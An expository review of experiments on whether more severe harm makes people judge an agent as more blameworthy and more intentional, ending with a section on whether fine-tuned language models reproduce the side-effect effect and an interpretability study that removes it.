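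Walster could not repeat the result a year later, and Kelly Shaver found no consistent effect of severity in three experiments published in 1970. He did find that people were more lenient towards someone who resembled them. He suggested that fear can also make observers blame the accused person less, because those who can imagine causing the same accident would not want others to blame them for it.

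Later evidence supports Walster's result, if not her explanation. In a 2000 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, Jennifer Robbennolt concluded that people assign more responsibility for worse outcomes. *To Blame is Human* (2022), a review of research on large-scale crises, reports a small positive link between severity and blame in most of the studies it covers. The link varied with the type of crisis and with who was at fault. It varied less with whether researchers asked about "blame" or used another term such as "responsibility", neither of which refers to anyone's state of mind.

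Mock juries show a similar pattern. In *The Effects of Injury Severity on Jury Negligence Decisions* (Greene, Johns and Bowman, 1999), 417 adults eligible for jury service, divided into 64 juries, considered a car accident in which the defendant had driven either carefully or carelessly and the other person's injuries were either mild or severe. By law, only the driving should have affected whether they found the defendant liable. The driving had a strong effect, and the injuries had a smaller one.

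Nobes and Martin also found a modest effect in their first experiment with the story of Cynthia and the leaf pile, where the children's deaths raised blame by 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. People who read about the deaths thought Cynthia had been more careless and had done more to cause the outcome. After accounting for those two judgments, Nobes and Martin could not distinguish the remaining effect of 0.13 points from zero.

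Blame does not keep rising with the damage either. Among the 189 people who read a harmful version of Oda's lieutenant story, median blame on a scale from 0 to 8 was 6 when all ten soldiers survived and 7 when five or all ten died.

### Punishing people whose intentions are clear

Severe harm might increase blame and punishment by persuading people that the agent intended it. If that were the whole explanation, severity should not affect blame or punishment when people already know what the agent was trying to do.

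Cushman tested this in 2008 with stories that separated what an agent wanted, what she believed and what happened. In one, a student in a sculpture class welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. Cushman varied whether the student wanted to burn her partner's hand, whether she thought the welding would burn it, and whether it did. Judgments of how wrong her action was depended mainly on her state of mind. Judgments of blame and punishment also depended on whether she had burned the hand.

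In Cushman's two-process account, an observer's reaction to the harm competes with the excuse that the agent meant well. Someone who causes an accident can therefore seem to deserve punishment even to an observer who knows she meant no harm.

In 2009, Cushman, Anna Dreber and two colleagues found the same thing with real money in their "trembling hand" game. One player divides $10 with another by choosing one of three dice to roll. One die usually gives the roller all the money, another usually splits it evenly, and the third usually gives everything to the other player. But any die can produce any of the three results, so a player who chooses the even-split die can still end up with everything.

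The second player knows which die the first player chose and can then add to or subtract from the first player's winnings. Second players responded to the choice of die, but also substantially to the result of the roll. Many took money from someone who had tried to be fair but rolled badly. They did not have to guess the first player's intentions, because the choice of die had already made those clear.

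*Why we forgive what can't be controlled* (Martin and Cushman, 2016) describes an odder case. A doctor can give his patient a treatment with a 66% chance of full recovery or one with a 33% chance. If the treatment he chooses fails, he can publish a prestigious paper about it. He chooses the better treatment anyway, and the patient does not recover. In another version, the patient is allergic to a medicine that the worse treatment requires, so the doctor has to use the better one.

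People assigned more punishment to the doctor who had freely chosen the better treatment than to the doctor who had no choice, even though they thought the first doctor had the better character. If the bad outcome had made them suspect the first doctor's motives, they should have been at least as suspicious of the second, because nobody knows which treatment he would have picked. Martin and Cushman conclude that people punished the first doctor more because they thought he had done more to cause the outcome.

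Causing harm is not enough for a heavy sentence, though. Nobes and Martin let participants give Cynthia anything from no punishment to more than ten years in jail. The table shows how many jailed her for at least a few weeks in the first experiment, and for any length of time in the second.

| What happened | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Cynthia was careless, nobody was hurt | 4 of 84 | 0 |
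| She was not careless, the children died | 14 of 41 | 10 of 57 |
| She was careless and the children died | 71 of 89 | 50 of 60 |

The two-process account did not predict that carelessness would matter so much. It also does not fit Nobes and Martin's finding that severity hardly affected blame once they accounted for negligence. The wording of the questions may explain part of the conflict. Cushman asked how much blame an agent *deserved*, which sounds close to asking about a penalty, whereas Nobes and Martin asked how blameworthy Cynthia was.

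Both sides agree that outcomes affect punishment directly. In Nobes and Martin's first experiment, the deaths raised punishment by 5.35 points on a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant a few months in jail. Controlling for perceived negligence, causation and intention reduced this effect only to 4.54 points. Severity can therefore greatly raise punishment without changing what people think the agent intended, so a harsher sentence is not evidence that they saw more intent.

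### Repeating the highway experiment

The main evidence that severity also raises ratings of intentionality is Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde's experiment with the mayor's highway and 32 French judges. Judges who read the severe version rated the mayor's blame at 5.59 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.53 among those who read the mild version (*d* = 1.40). The effect on intentionality was somewhat smaller but still large (*d* = 1.06).

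In *Not as Bad as Painted?*, Prochownik, Krebs and colleagues (2020) doubted that the mild version, in which the animals are only disturbed for a while, involved any harm. A participant who thinks the environment was not harmed has to deny that the mayor harmed it intentionally, whatever the mayor had in mind. If they are right, the experiment compared harm with no harm, and its result may be another example of the side-effect effect.

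To test this, Prochownik and colleagues repeated the experiment in Germany with 80 law students in their third semester or later and 80 people with no legal training. Anyone who rated the harm as unintentional then had to choose whether this was because the environment had not been harmed at all or because the mayor had harmed it unintentionally.

| | Law students | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionality, mild version (1 to 7) | 4.20 | 4.48 |
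| Intentionality, severe version | 4.95 | 6.00 |
| *d* for intentionality | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| *d* for blame | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Denied that the mayor harmed the environment, mild version | 24% | 12.5% |
| Denied it, severe version | 13% | 2.5% |

Severity raised ratings of intentionality in both groups, although the evidence for the law students was weak. Their result was statistically significant in a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction, but not in a two-tailed test (p = 0.078).

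Five law students had given the mild version a low rating because they thought there had been no harm. When Prochownik and colleagues excluded them, the mild group's average rose to 4.50, which cut the gap between the groups from 0.75 to 0.45 points. These five students therefore account for about 40% of the effect among law students. The remaining gap was no longer statistically significant, but a sample of this size would miss a true effect that small about seven times in ten.

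The explanation does not account for the laypeople's ratings. Only one of them gave the absence of harm as a reason, and removing that person changed nothing. When asked separately, five of the 40 who read the mild version denied that the mayor had harmed the environment. Even if all five had given the lowest possible intentionality rating, removing them would raise the average only from 4.48 to 4.98, still a full point below the severe version.

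A looser form of the objection might work better. Someone can accept that disturbing animals for a few months is a harm, but think it too slight for the phrase "intentionally harmed the environment". The question's wording encourages this response, because it refers to the environment, while the story describes only what happens to the animals.

Prochownik and colleagues therefore wrote four new stories in which even the lesser harm was clearly a harm. In one, a chief physician tests a new drug, and the patients lose either 10% of their hearing or all of it. They asked 194 law students and 200 laypeople to imagine being judges. This time severity had no significant effect on ratings of intentionality in either group.

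This result is weaker than it looks because people did not think the two levels of harm were very different. On a scale from 1 to 7, the law students rated the harm at 5.44 on average in the milder versions and 5.75 in the more severe ones, and the laypeople rated it at 5.54 and 5.97. In the new environmental story, the law students even thought the supposedly lesser harm was worse.

Blame also did not rise significantly in either group. If the more severe stories were not bad enough to increase blame, they cannot show whether severity increases blame without changing ratings of intent. The result does count against a large effect, however. For the laypeople, the data are compatible with a true effect of at most about 0.5, roughly half the effect in the highway story. For the law students, the upper limit is about 0.4, so an effect as large as the one in the highway story remains possible.

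A follow-up, *How Much Harm Does It Take?* (2025), used harms that people saw as differing more in severity. Severity still had no effect on judgments of intentionality among legal experts or laypeople. This rules out the most obvious explanation for the earlier result, that the harms were too similar. It also suggests that the effect depends on something about the highway story, most likely its mild version, in which everything returns to normal.

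A much larger cross-cultural study of severity and judgments of intentionality and knowledge, by Kneer, Ivar Hannikainen and 15 others, could show whether the effect extends beyond that story. *How Much Harm Does It Take?* cites it as a 2022 manuscript in preparation.

### When luck decides the damage

In the highway story, the mayor knows beforehand how bad the damage will be, so even a reliable effect there would not show whether people see more intent in a harm that turns out worse by chance.

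García Olier (2019), in *Criminal Justice Administration and Biased Mens Rea Assessments*, tested chance severity with a story based on a real accident in 2004. A contractor wants to move a bulldozer so that roadwork can continue. A colleague warns him that it is in poor condition and that driving it could injure or kill people. He replies that he doesn't care. He then loses control on a slope, and the bulldozer falls ten metres onto another road. García Olier varied only what happened next, and asked whether the driver had intentionally caused the accident. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7.

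| Result of the fall | 83 Colombian judges | 68 Dutch law students |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody hurt | 3.68 | 4.65 |
| Two people slightly injured | 3.67 | 4.29 |
| Two people seriously injured | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Two people killed | 3.38 | 4.28 |

Average ratings do not rise with severity in either group, and they are near the middle of the scale, so they had room to rise. Each version had only about 20 readers, which is too few to detect a small effect. But if severity had affected the Colombian judges as much as it affected the French ones, the experiment would probably have detected it.

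The wording of García Olier's question may have hidden an effect, though. The driver caused the same accident in every version, because the bulldozer always left the road. A participant could think he intended the deaths more than he would have intended a minor injury, and still give the same answer about the accident. The word "accident" also suggests that the event was unintentional.

Other experiments in which chance determined the severity of the harm have mostly found no effect. One was Oda's experiment with the lieutenant story, in which many ratings of intentionality were at the top of the scale even when nobody died. He was testing the idea that people have evolved to err on the side of suspicion, because overlooking a hostile person can do more harm than suspecting a harmless one. Overlooking hostility is more dangerous when the damage is worse, so worse harm should make people readier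 to see intent. His results did not support this, but he notes that people may respond more to the harm someone could do in future than to the harm already done.

*Making sense of business failure* (Strohmaier, 2020) describes experiments in which nobody could foresee how badly a company director's suppliers would suffer. Severity affected ratings of intentionality in only one of the first four experiments (4.00 against 3.28). Frank Fincham found in 1982 that people saw more desire to do damage when outcomes were worse, which also suggests that severity affects judgments of intent.

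Ratings of intent did not rise with the deaths in Cynthia's story, but almost nobody thought she wanted to hurt anyone. Nobes and colleagues had the same problem with the homeowner who kills an innocent family friend. These studies are good evidence that people do not invent an intention to harm when the story gives them no reason to suspect one, but little evidence about cases where observers are already in doubt.

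### Asking what the agent wanted

In most of the experiments that found an effect, participants judged whether the agent harmed someone or something "intentionally". As responses to the chairman story showed, many people will say that an agent caused harm intentionally but deny that the harm was the agent's intention. The French judges may therefore have given a higher rating in the severe version without thinking that the mayor wanted the animals to die.

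In *When Does Knowledge Become Intent?*, Mueller and colleagues studied judgments about employers who know that their workers are at risk. People treated the harm as if it were intended when deciding whether an employer was liable, but they did not choose "intentional" as the best description of the employer's state of mind. Mueller and colleagues suggest that people may be fitting the liability decision to a moral judgment they have already made, although they can still tell the different states of mind apart.

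Even a small known risk was enough for people to treat the harm as intentional. It made no difference whether the employer knew *who* would be hurt, but people judged the harm less intentional if he did not know *when* it would happen, and few judged it intentional if he did not know *how*. Mueller and colleagues did not vary how bad the injury was, so they did not test for a severity effect. But their results suggest that a severity effect on ratings of "intentionally" could reflect blame. To tell these apart, an experiment needs to ask about the agent's aim separately.

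### An experiment that could settle the question

Suppose a dam operator opens a gate during a storm and floods a farm below. The farmer is a neighbour he has quarrelled with, but the reservoir had also nearly reached the level at which the rules require him to open the gate. Readers could reasonably disagree about whether he wanted to flood the farm, so their average rating of his intent should be near the middle of the scale, with room to rise or fall.

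Before he decides, an engineer tells him that the water will probably ruin one field. In other versions of the story, the engineer says it will probably ruin the whole farm. The actual damage depends on whether a floating tree trunk blocks a channel downstream. An experimenter could vary the forecast and the actual damage separately, which gives four versions.

Comparing versions with the same forecast but different damage would show the effect of chance severity. The operator's quarrel with the farmer cannot influence where a tree trunk drifts, so the extra damage is not evidence that he wanted it. If people still rated intent higher when the whole farm was lost, severity itself would be affecting their judgment. Comparing versions with the same damage but different forecasts would show the effect of foreseen severity, as in the highway story.

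Losing even one field is clearly a harm, so the main objection to the mild version of the highway story doesn't apply. The experimenter should still check beforehand that people think losing the whole farm is much worse, given what happened with the four German stories.

Each participant should answer only one question, because people who answer several may adjust their answers to make them consistent. Separate groups would be asked how much the operator wanted to flood the farm, whether he flooded it intentionally, whether he knew what would happen, or how much they blame him. The blame question is also a check on the experiment, since we can conclude little from flat ratings of intent if blame does not rise with the damage.

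The number of participants matters as well. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, a researcher needs about

*n* = 21 / *d*²

people in each group, if she uses the usual two-tailed test. An effect as large as the one among the French judges requires only about 19 people per group. The effect among German law students (*d* = 0.40) requires about 131, and a small effect (*d* = 0.2) about 525. García Olier's groups of about 20 could reliably detect only an effect about as large as the French one.

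With several stories like the dam, four versions of each and a separate group for each question, the study would need thousands of participants. That is too many to recruit from judges alone, but enough laypeople could be recruited online. The researchers should also decide in advance how small an effect they would treat as no effect, so that a result below that threshold could count as evidence that severity does not affect ratings of intent, and not just as a failure to detect an effect.

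## Experiments that separate the explanations

Worse outcomes clearly raise blame, whether or not they affect ratings of intent, and the four explanations differ on when that rise should shrink or disappear. Experimenters can therefore compare the explanations by changing something other than the harm. They can state how probable the harm was, show readers both endings, vary the agent's character, or have the harm happen by a fluke. The table shows how ratings should change under each explanation.

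| Change to the experiment | Blame comes first | Hindsight | Meaning of "intentional" | Sound inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The story states the probability of harm | Effect shrinks but remains | Effect disappears | Effect remains if the agent foresaw the harm | No effect if the story also explains the act |
| Readers see both endings | Effect shrinks | Effect shrinks | Effect remains | No effect |
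| The agent has a bad character | Blame and intent rise | No change | Ratings rise if character reveals an attitude to the harm | Intent rises if character makes an attack likelier |
| The harm is a fluke | Blame and intent rise | Foresight rises, intent hardly changes | A bad fluke can still count as intentional | No effect |

Supporters of these views might dispute some of the entries. Alicke, for example, could say that a strong enough wish to blame would persist despite any comparison.

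### Telling people the odds

In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (2023), Kneer and Skoczeń ran ten experiments with 2,043 people. In their main story, a strawberry farmer named Ms. Russel houses her fruit pickers near a river that flooded two years ago. She decides there will be no flood this year and spends the money for flood protection on new kitchens. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other an unexpected downpour floods the houses at night, killing a worker and his two children.

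People who read about the deaths thought a flood had been more probable and Russel more negligent, and they blamed her more. A mediation analysis supported the hindsight view's explanation that the deaths made readers think Russel had less reason to expect a dry year, so they judged her more negligent and therefore more blameworthy. Once the analysis accounted for these judgments, the remaining effect on blame was not significant, but about two-thirds of the effect on punishment remained.

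Kneer and Skoczeń then tried three ways of correcting the bias. Some readers estimated the probability of a flood before learning the ending. Others read both endings and then learned which one had happened. A third group read that an expert witness had testified in court that the chance of a flood that year was 5%. The table shows the size of the outcome effect (*d*) for each method.

| What readers did | Probability of a flood | Negligence | Blame | Punishment |
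|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read one ending | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Estimated the probability first | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Considered the other ending | Not significant | Not significant | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Read the expert's estimate | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Estimating the probability first reduced the effect least. When Kneer and Skoczeń combined these results with those from a second story, about a man who speeds through an intersection while testing a repaired car, estimating first did not reliably reduce the effect on judgments of negligence or blame. Readers could revise their estimates when they learned the ending. Considering the other ending worked better, and the expert's estimate worked best.

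Kneer and Skoczeń slightly overstate their result when they say that the expert's estimate "cancels out" the hindsight bias. The remaining effect on negligence was not significant, but only 169 people took part, and detecting an effect of 0.28 reliably would take about 270 people for each ending. More than half of the participants put the probability of a flood above 5% after reading that it was 5%. The estimate probably removed most of the bias, and might have removed more if everyone had accepted it.

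This is good evidence for the hindsight view, at least for judgments of negligence. It is weaker evidence against Alicke, who also expects clear facts to leave less room for distortion. The remaining blame is harder to explain by hindsight, because readers no longer saw much difference in probability or negligence. It could come from a wish to blame, or from the direct reaction to harm that Cushman describes in his two-process account.

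Correcting people's estimate of the risk would also do little to change their minds if they think the outcome should count, as most participants did in Aiyer and colleagues' heart operation experiment.

These experiments provide limited evidence about the severity effect because Kneer and Skoczeń compared a disaster to a harmless outcome and asked about recklessness and negligence, but not intent.

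### Comparing the lucky and the unlucky agent

A rating that changes with the outcome is a mistake only if the outcome should not count. To find out whether people think it should, Kneer and Skoczeń propose showing them two agents who differ only in the outcome. If the outcome is part of what "blameworthy" means, people should still rate the agents differently. If the ratings no longer differ, people who read only one story were probably misapplying their own concept.

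Most people who read about both mothers in Kneer and Machery's bathtub story did not endorse blaming the unlucky one more, although a large minority endorsed punishing her more. In the flood story, most of the 84 people who read both versions blamed the two farmers equally, but only 49% punished them equally. In the driving story, 86% blamed the two drivers equally and 48% punished them equally.

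The French judges' answers to the two chairman stories showed that the contrast between harming and helping passes the same test. The judges in the highway study each read only one version, so nobody knows whether they would defend rating the worse harm as more intentional. If they would not, the view that badness is part of the meaning of "intentional" would still explain the chairman results but not the severity effect.

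The share of people who treat the two agents alike depends on how directly they compare them. Frisch and colleagues also used the bathtub story, but had people answer a 32-item questionnaire between the two versions. Across their three experiments, only 41% gave the same moral judgment for both outcomes.

The order of the stories also mattered in Frisch and colleagues' second experiment, where the outcome had a much smaller effect on people who read about the drowning first. Frisch and colleagues suggest that these people could not put the death out of their minds when they judged the lucky caretaker. If so, some people who rate both caretakers alike are letting one child's death count against a woman whose own charge was unharmed, rather than setting luck aside. Equal ratings are good evidence that people want to treat like cases alike, but they do not show which of the two ratings people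 would think was right.

### A bad director and a good one

The hindsight explanation gives no reason to expect an agent's character to affect judgments of intent, but the explanation based on the wish to blame does. In the five experiments by Strohmaier and Kneer, Devin, the director of a failing suitcase manufacturer, orders more goods without warning his suppliers that the company may collapse. A warning might lead them to stop delivering, which would cause the collapse. The company fails and the suppliers lose money. In some versions they can easily absorb the loss, and in others they go out of business. Neither Devin nor his adviser could have known which would happen.

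In the first two experiments, Devin had either helped to set up animal shelters or used his influence to block them. Later experiments used several other signs of good or bad character. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that Devin intentionally damaged the suppliers.

| Participants | Bad director | Good director | *d* for character | Effect of severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
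| 254 Dutch laypeople | 5.09 | 4.14 | 0.58 | Not significant |
| 239 Dutch laypeople | 5.30 | 4.52 | 0.53 | Not significant |
| 246 mostly American laypeople | 4.48 | 3.13 | 0.84 | Not significant |
| 306 laypeople recruited online | 4.45 | 2.86 | 0.97 | *d* = 0.40 |
| 401 insolvency professionals | 3.46 | 2.24 | 0.74 | Not significant |

Bad character also raised agreement that Devin *knew* he would damage the suppliers, by 0.82 to 1.22 points in every experiment. Severity raised it only in the third experiment, by 0.37 points.

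The professionals were specialists, and most investigated or decided directors' liability in their work. On average, they put the chance that the company would fail at 56.5% when Devin was a bad man and 47.2% when he was a good one. That difference could matter in court, because a director's liability can depend on whether failure was more likely than not.

However, the two directors differed in more than how they treated animals. In the first three experiments, the bad director also said or showed that he did not care about his suppliers, and in the first two, the good director placed the orders reluctantly. If badness is part of the meaning of "intentional", indifference to the harm should raise ratings, and Uttich and Lombrozo would treat it as evidence of what Devin valued. These results therefore do not show that irrelevant facts about a person distort judgments of intent.

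An experiment by the legal scholar Janice Nadler, which Strohmaier describes, separates the explanations more clearly. In it, a skier loses control and kills someone in a collision. People rated the death as more intentional when the skier was a lazy and unreliable worker than when the skier was a model employee who volunteered at an animal shelter. Laziness at work is not evidence of how someone feels about hitting a stranger, so this result fits Alicke's view better than its rivals.

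The weak effect of severity on intent ratings is informative because character moved the same ratings by half a standard deviation or more, so the question could clearly detect a change in opinion. But a story that barely raises blame is a poor test of whether the wish to blame raises intent ratings, and the worse outcome increased blame only in the first experiment. Average blame among lay participants was already between about 5.4 and 6.6 out of 7. Strohmaier suggests that people may care less about bankrupt suppliers than about a damaged environment.

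Jenifer Siegel, Molly Crockett and Raymond Dolan reported in 2017 that outcomes affect blame more when the agent is a bad person. That would make sense if people look for a reason to condemn someone they already dislike. Strohmaier and Kneer found no such pattern in any of the five experiments.

### Harm that comes about by a fluke

Philosophers use the term *deviant causal chain* for cases in which an agent brings something about in a way that she did not plan or expect. For example, an assassin misses his victim but startles him into falling off a balcony to his death. The assassin has killed him, but not in the way he planned. People can disagree about what the agent meant to do in such cases, so they are a good place to look for the distortion that Alicke predicts.

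In *Causal deviance and the ascription of intent and blame*, Rogers, Alicke and colleagues (2019) tested this with three stories. In the first, Melissa is at home with her daughter when she hears a man in the kitchen. She fires at a window to scare him off, but the bullet bounces off a beam and misses him by less than an inch. The man is a neighbour who has walked in through an open door. In one version Melissa is the quarrelsome neighbour whom everybody dislikes, and in the other he is.

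The 93 students who read this story blamed Melissa more when she was dislikable (6.81 against 5.00 on a scale from 0 to 10). They also thought she was better able to foresee what happened, and they rated her intent to injure the man higher (4.69 against 3.20). They thought she had come closer to killing him, although the bullet missed by the same distance in both versions.

In the second story, Melissa shoots at her husband from a car after a violent quarrel. She has never fired a gun, and she doesn't aim or check that it is loaded. The bullet hits him in the heart. Melissa was an abusive wife in one version and the victim of an abusive husband in the other. 234 students judged the killing.

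| Rating from 0 to 10 | Abusive Melissa | Abused Melissa |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | 8.96 | 6.88 |
| The killing was intentional | 7.69 | 6.31 |
| She thought the shot would probably kill him | 5.07 | 4.35 |
| She wanted to kill him | 6.96 | 6.54 |

The last difference was not significant. Disapproval of Melissa made students more willing to call the killing intentional, but it had little effect on what they thought she wanted. The same gap between the two questions appears in the chairman story, which suggests that dislike affects whether people use the word "intentional" more than it affects what they think a person is trying to do.

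In the third story, a hijacker forces a pilot at gunpoint to fly to Cuba. Students rated the diversion as more intentional if the pilot was secretly delighted because his mistress lived there than if the story mentioned no such feelings (5.30 against 3.91). The average was higher still, at 6.70, if he had been planning to go to Cuba anyway. In this case, a reader could reasonably say that the pilot acted more willingly because he got what he wanted.

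For each of three stories, Rogers and colleagues fitted a model in which the agent's character or attitude affects blame, blame affects a judgment such as foresight, and that judgment affects judged intent. The data fitted this order in all three, but the researchers did not test whether the reverse order fitted equally well, so the result does not prove that blame came first. The evidence was also weak in the near-miss story, where the 95% confidence interval for the whole path (0.005 to 0.366) only just excluded zero.

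Inferring intent from character could also be defensible, since someone who constantly picks fights may be more willing than most people to let a bullet hit somebody. Rogers and colleagues accept that past behaviour can be good evidence of motive, but they argue that the facts they varied gave people a reason to dislike the agent without clarifying what the agent meant to do. Their argument is more convincing for judgments of the bullet's distance, which the agent's temper could not affect, than for judgments of intent.

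Judgments about flukes also provide evidence that badness affects the meaning of "intentional". In an experiment by Knobe, a man named Jake shoots at a target to win a rifle contest. When Jake was an expert, 79% of people said he hit the bull's-eye intentionally, compared with 28% when he was a poor shot whose hand slipped. In another version, Jake shoots his aunt for her money. There, 95% called the killing intentional when he was an expert, and 76% did when his hand slipped. People seem to require much less skill for a bad result to count as intentional, perhaps because bad aim doesn't excuse a murderer.

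But Jake wanted his aunt to die, and the experiment compares murder with a sporting success. None of these studies varied how much harm the fluke caused. The closest is García Olier's experiment with a story about a runaway bulldozer, in which ratings of intentionality did not rise with the injuries.

### Victims, bystanders and robots

Most participants in these experiments judge as bystanders, though real accusations usually come from the people who suffered the harm. If a wish to blame drives the severity effect, the effect should be stronger in victims. Frisch and colleagues asked people to imagine themselves as the careless party, the victim or a bystander. In the scenario for their largest experiment, which had 576 participants, a caretaker leaves a toddler by the bath, and the victim is the child's mother.

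The drowning made moral judgments harsher by about the same amount in every role. The average rating of wrongness, blame and impermissibility rose from 4.18 to 4.73 on a scale from 1 to 5. Punishment rose from 2.80 to 4.46, again with no reliable difference between roles.

People in different roles did want to behave differently afterwards. Victims of the worse outcome became much keener to assert themselves (*d* = 0.95) and much less keen to be friendly and understanding (*d* = −1.5). Bystanders who imagined meeting the caretaker changed in the same directions, but about half as much. These changes were almost unrelated to changes in moral judgment. A victim can therefore become more hostile after a worse harm without thinking any worse of the person who caused it, so we can't tell from a fierce response to a disaster how intentional the victim believes it was.

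Briefly imagining being a bereaved mother is very different from being one, so the similar judgments do not rule out a stronger wish to blame among real victims. Frisch and colleagues also never asked about intent. But in their first experiment, in which a student may burn a partner's hand while welding, they told people whether the student meant to do it. They found no sign that this information changed the effect of the outcome, which suggests that when people punish bad luck more, it is not because they take it as evidence of malice.

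The usual effect can reverse when the agent is a machine. Stuart and Kneer (*Guilty Artificial Minds*, 2021) told 513 people about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company, or a robot with artificial intelligence that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or did not. The story ended either with heavy rain diluting the fertiliser and nobody falling ill, or with a dry season leaving the water badly polluted and many people falling ill.

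Readers judged the action about equally wrong whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot, and what Jarvis knew mattered far more than the weather. But the outcome's effect depended on the kind of agent. Readers blamed the robot less when the pollution made people ill than when it did not, and they also thought the robot had known less. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect.

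Hindsight cannot easily explain this, because an illness that looks more foreseeable in retrospect should make the robot seem to have known more. Alicke's view explains it better if people look for someone it is satisfying to blame. When the harm is serious, they may blame the programmers or the company that deployed the robot rather than the robot, and then lower their estimate of the robot's knowledge to fit the verdict that a human is responsible.

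The evidence is slight, however. The experiment used one story, had about 43 readers for each of its 12 versions, and found a small interaction between agent and outcome in ratings of wrongness. People's ideas about what a robot can know have probably also changed since 2021, because many people now talk to AI systems every day.

### What remains of each view

Hindsight is the best-supported explanation of why unlucky people seem more negligent, and by making them seem negligent it explains much of the extra blame they receive. Correcting people's estimates of how likely the harm was reduces both the perceived negligence and the blame. Hindsight does not explain why character affects ratings of intent, why people punish bad luck even when they can see it was luck, or why the robot seemed to know less.

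**The wish to blame** can explain how dislike of an agent affects judgments of foresight, causation and intentional action. Rogers and colleagues found such effects where the facts were ambiguous, as Alicke's model predicts. But this evidence comes from varying how nasty the agent was. The explanation extends to severity only if a worse harm arouses enough hostility to have the same effects, and Strohmaier and Kneer's experiments mostly failed to find that. The finding that victims and bystanders made equal judgments also counts slightly against this view.

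**The meaning of "intentional"** remains a good explanation of the contrast between harming and helping, and Jake's lucky shot also supports it. We don't yet know whether people would stand by a contrast between harm and worse harm. If they would, any effect of severity on ratings of "intentionally", including in the evidence from 12 countries that Kneer and Skoczeń mention, is probably part of the concept. If they would withdraw it, the effect is probably an error.

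These experiments have not seriously tested **sound inference**, because their stories usually explain what the agent was thinking, which leaves little to infer from the damage. A fair test would leave the cause open. Readers could learn that a warehouse fire had done either slight or enormous damage, then estimate the chance of arson. Half of them would also learn that a sudden change in the wind had determined how far the fire spread. If people reason well, the amount of damage should affect estimates only among readers who weren't told about the wind.

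## Whether language models show the effect

A large language model will answer when a user asks whether a harm was deliberate. It learned to produce text from a very large amount of human writing and could have picked up the severity effect there.

### Where a model could learn it

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In the first, *pretraining*, it learns to predict how text continues. If people write "deliberate" more often about a crash that killed fifty people than about one that dented a bumper, a good predictor will reproduce that pattern, whether the writers wanted someone to blame, were biased by hindsight or reasoned soundly. News coverage could add another distortion. If newspapers publish ten articles about a deadly attack for every one about an equally deadly accident, a model that learned the frequency of attacks from the number of articles would start with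 odds of an attack, rather than an accident, that are ten times too high.

In *fine-tuning*, developers train the model further to follow instructions and give the kind of answer people want. The model learns to imitate example answers that people write, or to favour the answers they prefer when comparing pairs. A rater who thinks a driver who killed two children "must have known" will tend to prefer an answer that agrees. Fine-tuning can also counteract the effect if developers use it to discourage accusations without evidence.

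A model may also give human-like answers because its training text includes psychology papers. It could repeat the published result for Knobe's chairman story without showing the same effect in an unfamiliar one.

### Before and after fine-tuning

*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tests models from three families, each before and after fine-tuning, to find out which stage of training matters. The models read 80 short stories in which someone knowingly causes a side effect and does not care about it. The side effect is harmful in half the stories and beneficial in the other half. In one story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline although he knows it will kill babies, and the model rates from 0 to 10 whether he intentionally caused their deaths.

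Each model answered each question 283 times. The table shows the gap between the average ratings for harmful and beneficial side effects, with human figures for comparison. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values learned during training.

| | Gap before fine-tuning | Gap after | Harmful, after | Beneficial, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.05 | 1.70 | 6.97 | 5.27 |
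| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 8.15 | 6.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 8.06 | 6.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.09 | 3.08 | 7.76 | 4.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 9.92 | 6.09 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 | 9.83 | 3.76 |
| People | | 3.15 | 7.62 | 4.47 |

The side-effect effect was small or absent before fine-tuning and clear in every model afterwards. Llama and Mistral ended with about half the human gap, and the largest Gemma with nearly twice as much. The human figures are rough, since they come from 22 people who read only 20 of the stories. The gap grew with model size in the Gemma family but not in the Llama family. All six models are small by 2026 standards.

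Raimondi and colleagues think that pretraining teaches a model which words occur together without making it judge consistently, and that fine-tuning then brings out an asymmetry already latent in the text. The pretrained models may instead have been bad at using a rating scale. Wu and Shi (2026) found this problem in a newer model, Gemma 4 12B, in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*. They had it rate motives from 1 to 6 in texts that stated why someone had acted. The fine-tuned version rated texts stating a motive more than two points higher than texts stating the opposite one, but the pretrained version separated them by only half a point. If a model's ratings barely reflect a motive stated in the text, its failure to show the side-effect effect is not very informative.

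Raimondi and colleagues found some evidence against this. They compared the models' internal states for harmful and beneficial stories at each *layer*, one of the successive steps in which a model processes text. The states hardly differed in the pretrained models, but they did differ in the middle and later layers of the fine-tuned ones. However, the states were measured just before the model gave its rating, so the difference could partly reflect whether the model was about to give a higher or lower number.

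They then tried to remove the effect. They ran a story through the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of a model, stopped the fine-tuned version at one layer, replaced its internal state with the pretrained version's state at that layer, and let it finish. They repeated this for every layer. At the layer where this worked best, the gap fell from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma 2 9B.

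Raimondi and colleagues changed only one layer's state, but that state carries the results of all the layers before it, so the swap undoes much of the fine-tuning up to that point. This makes the disappearance of the effect less surprising. The swap also lowered scores on general tests. They report losses of about 1%, which is fair as an average, but Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 56% to 46%.

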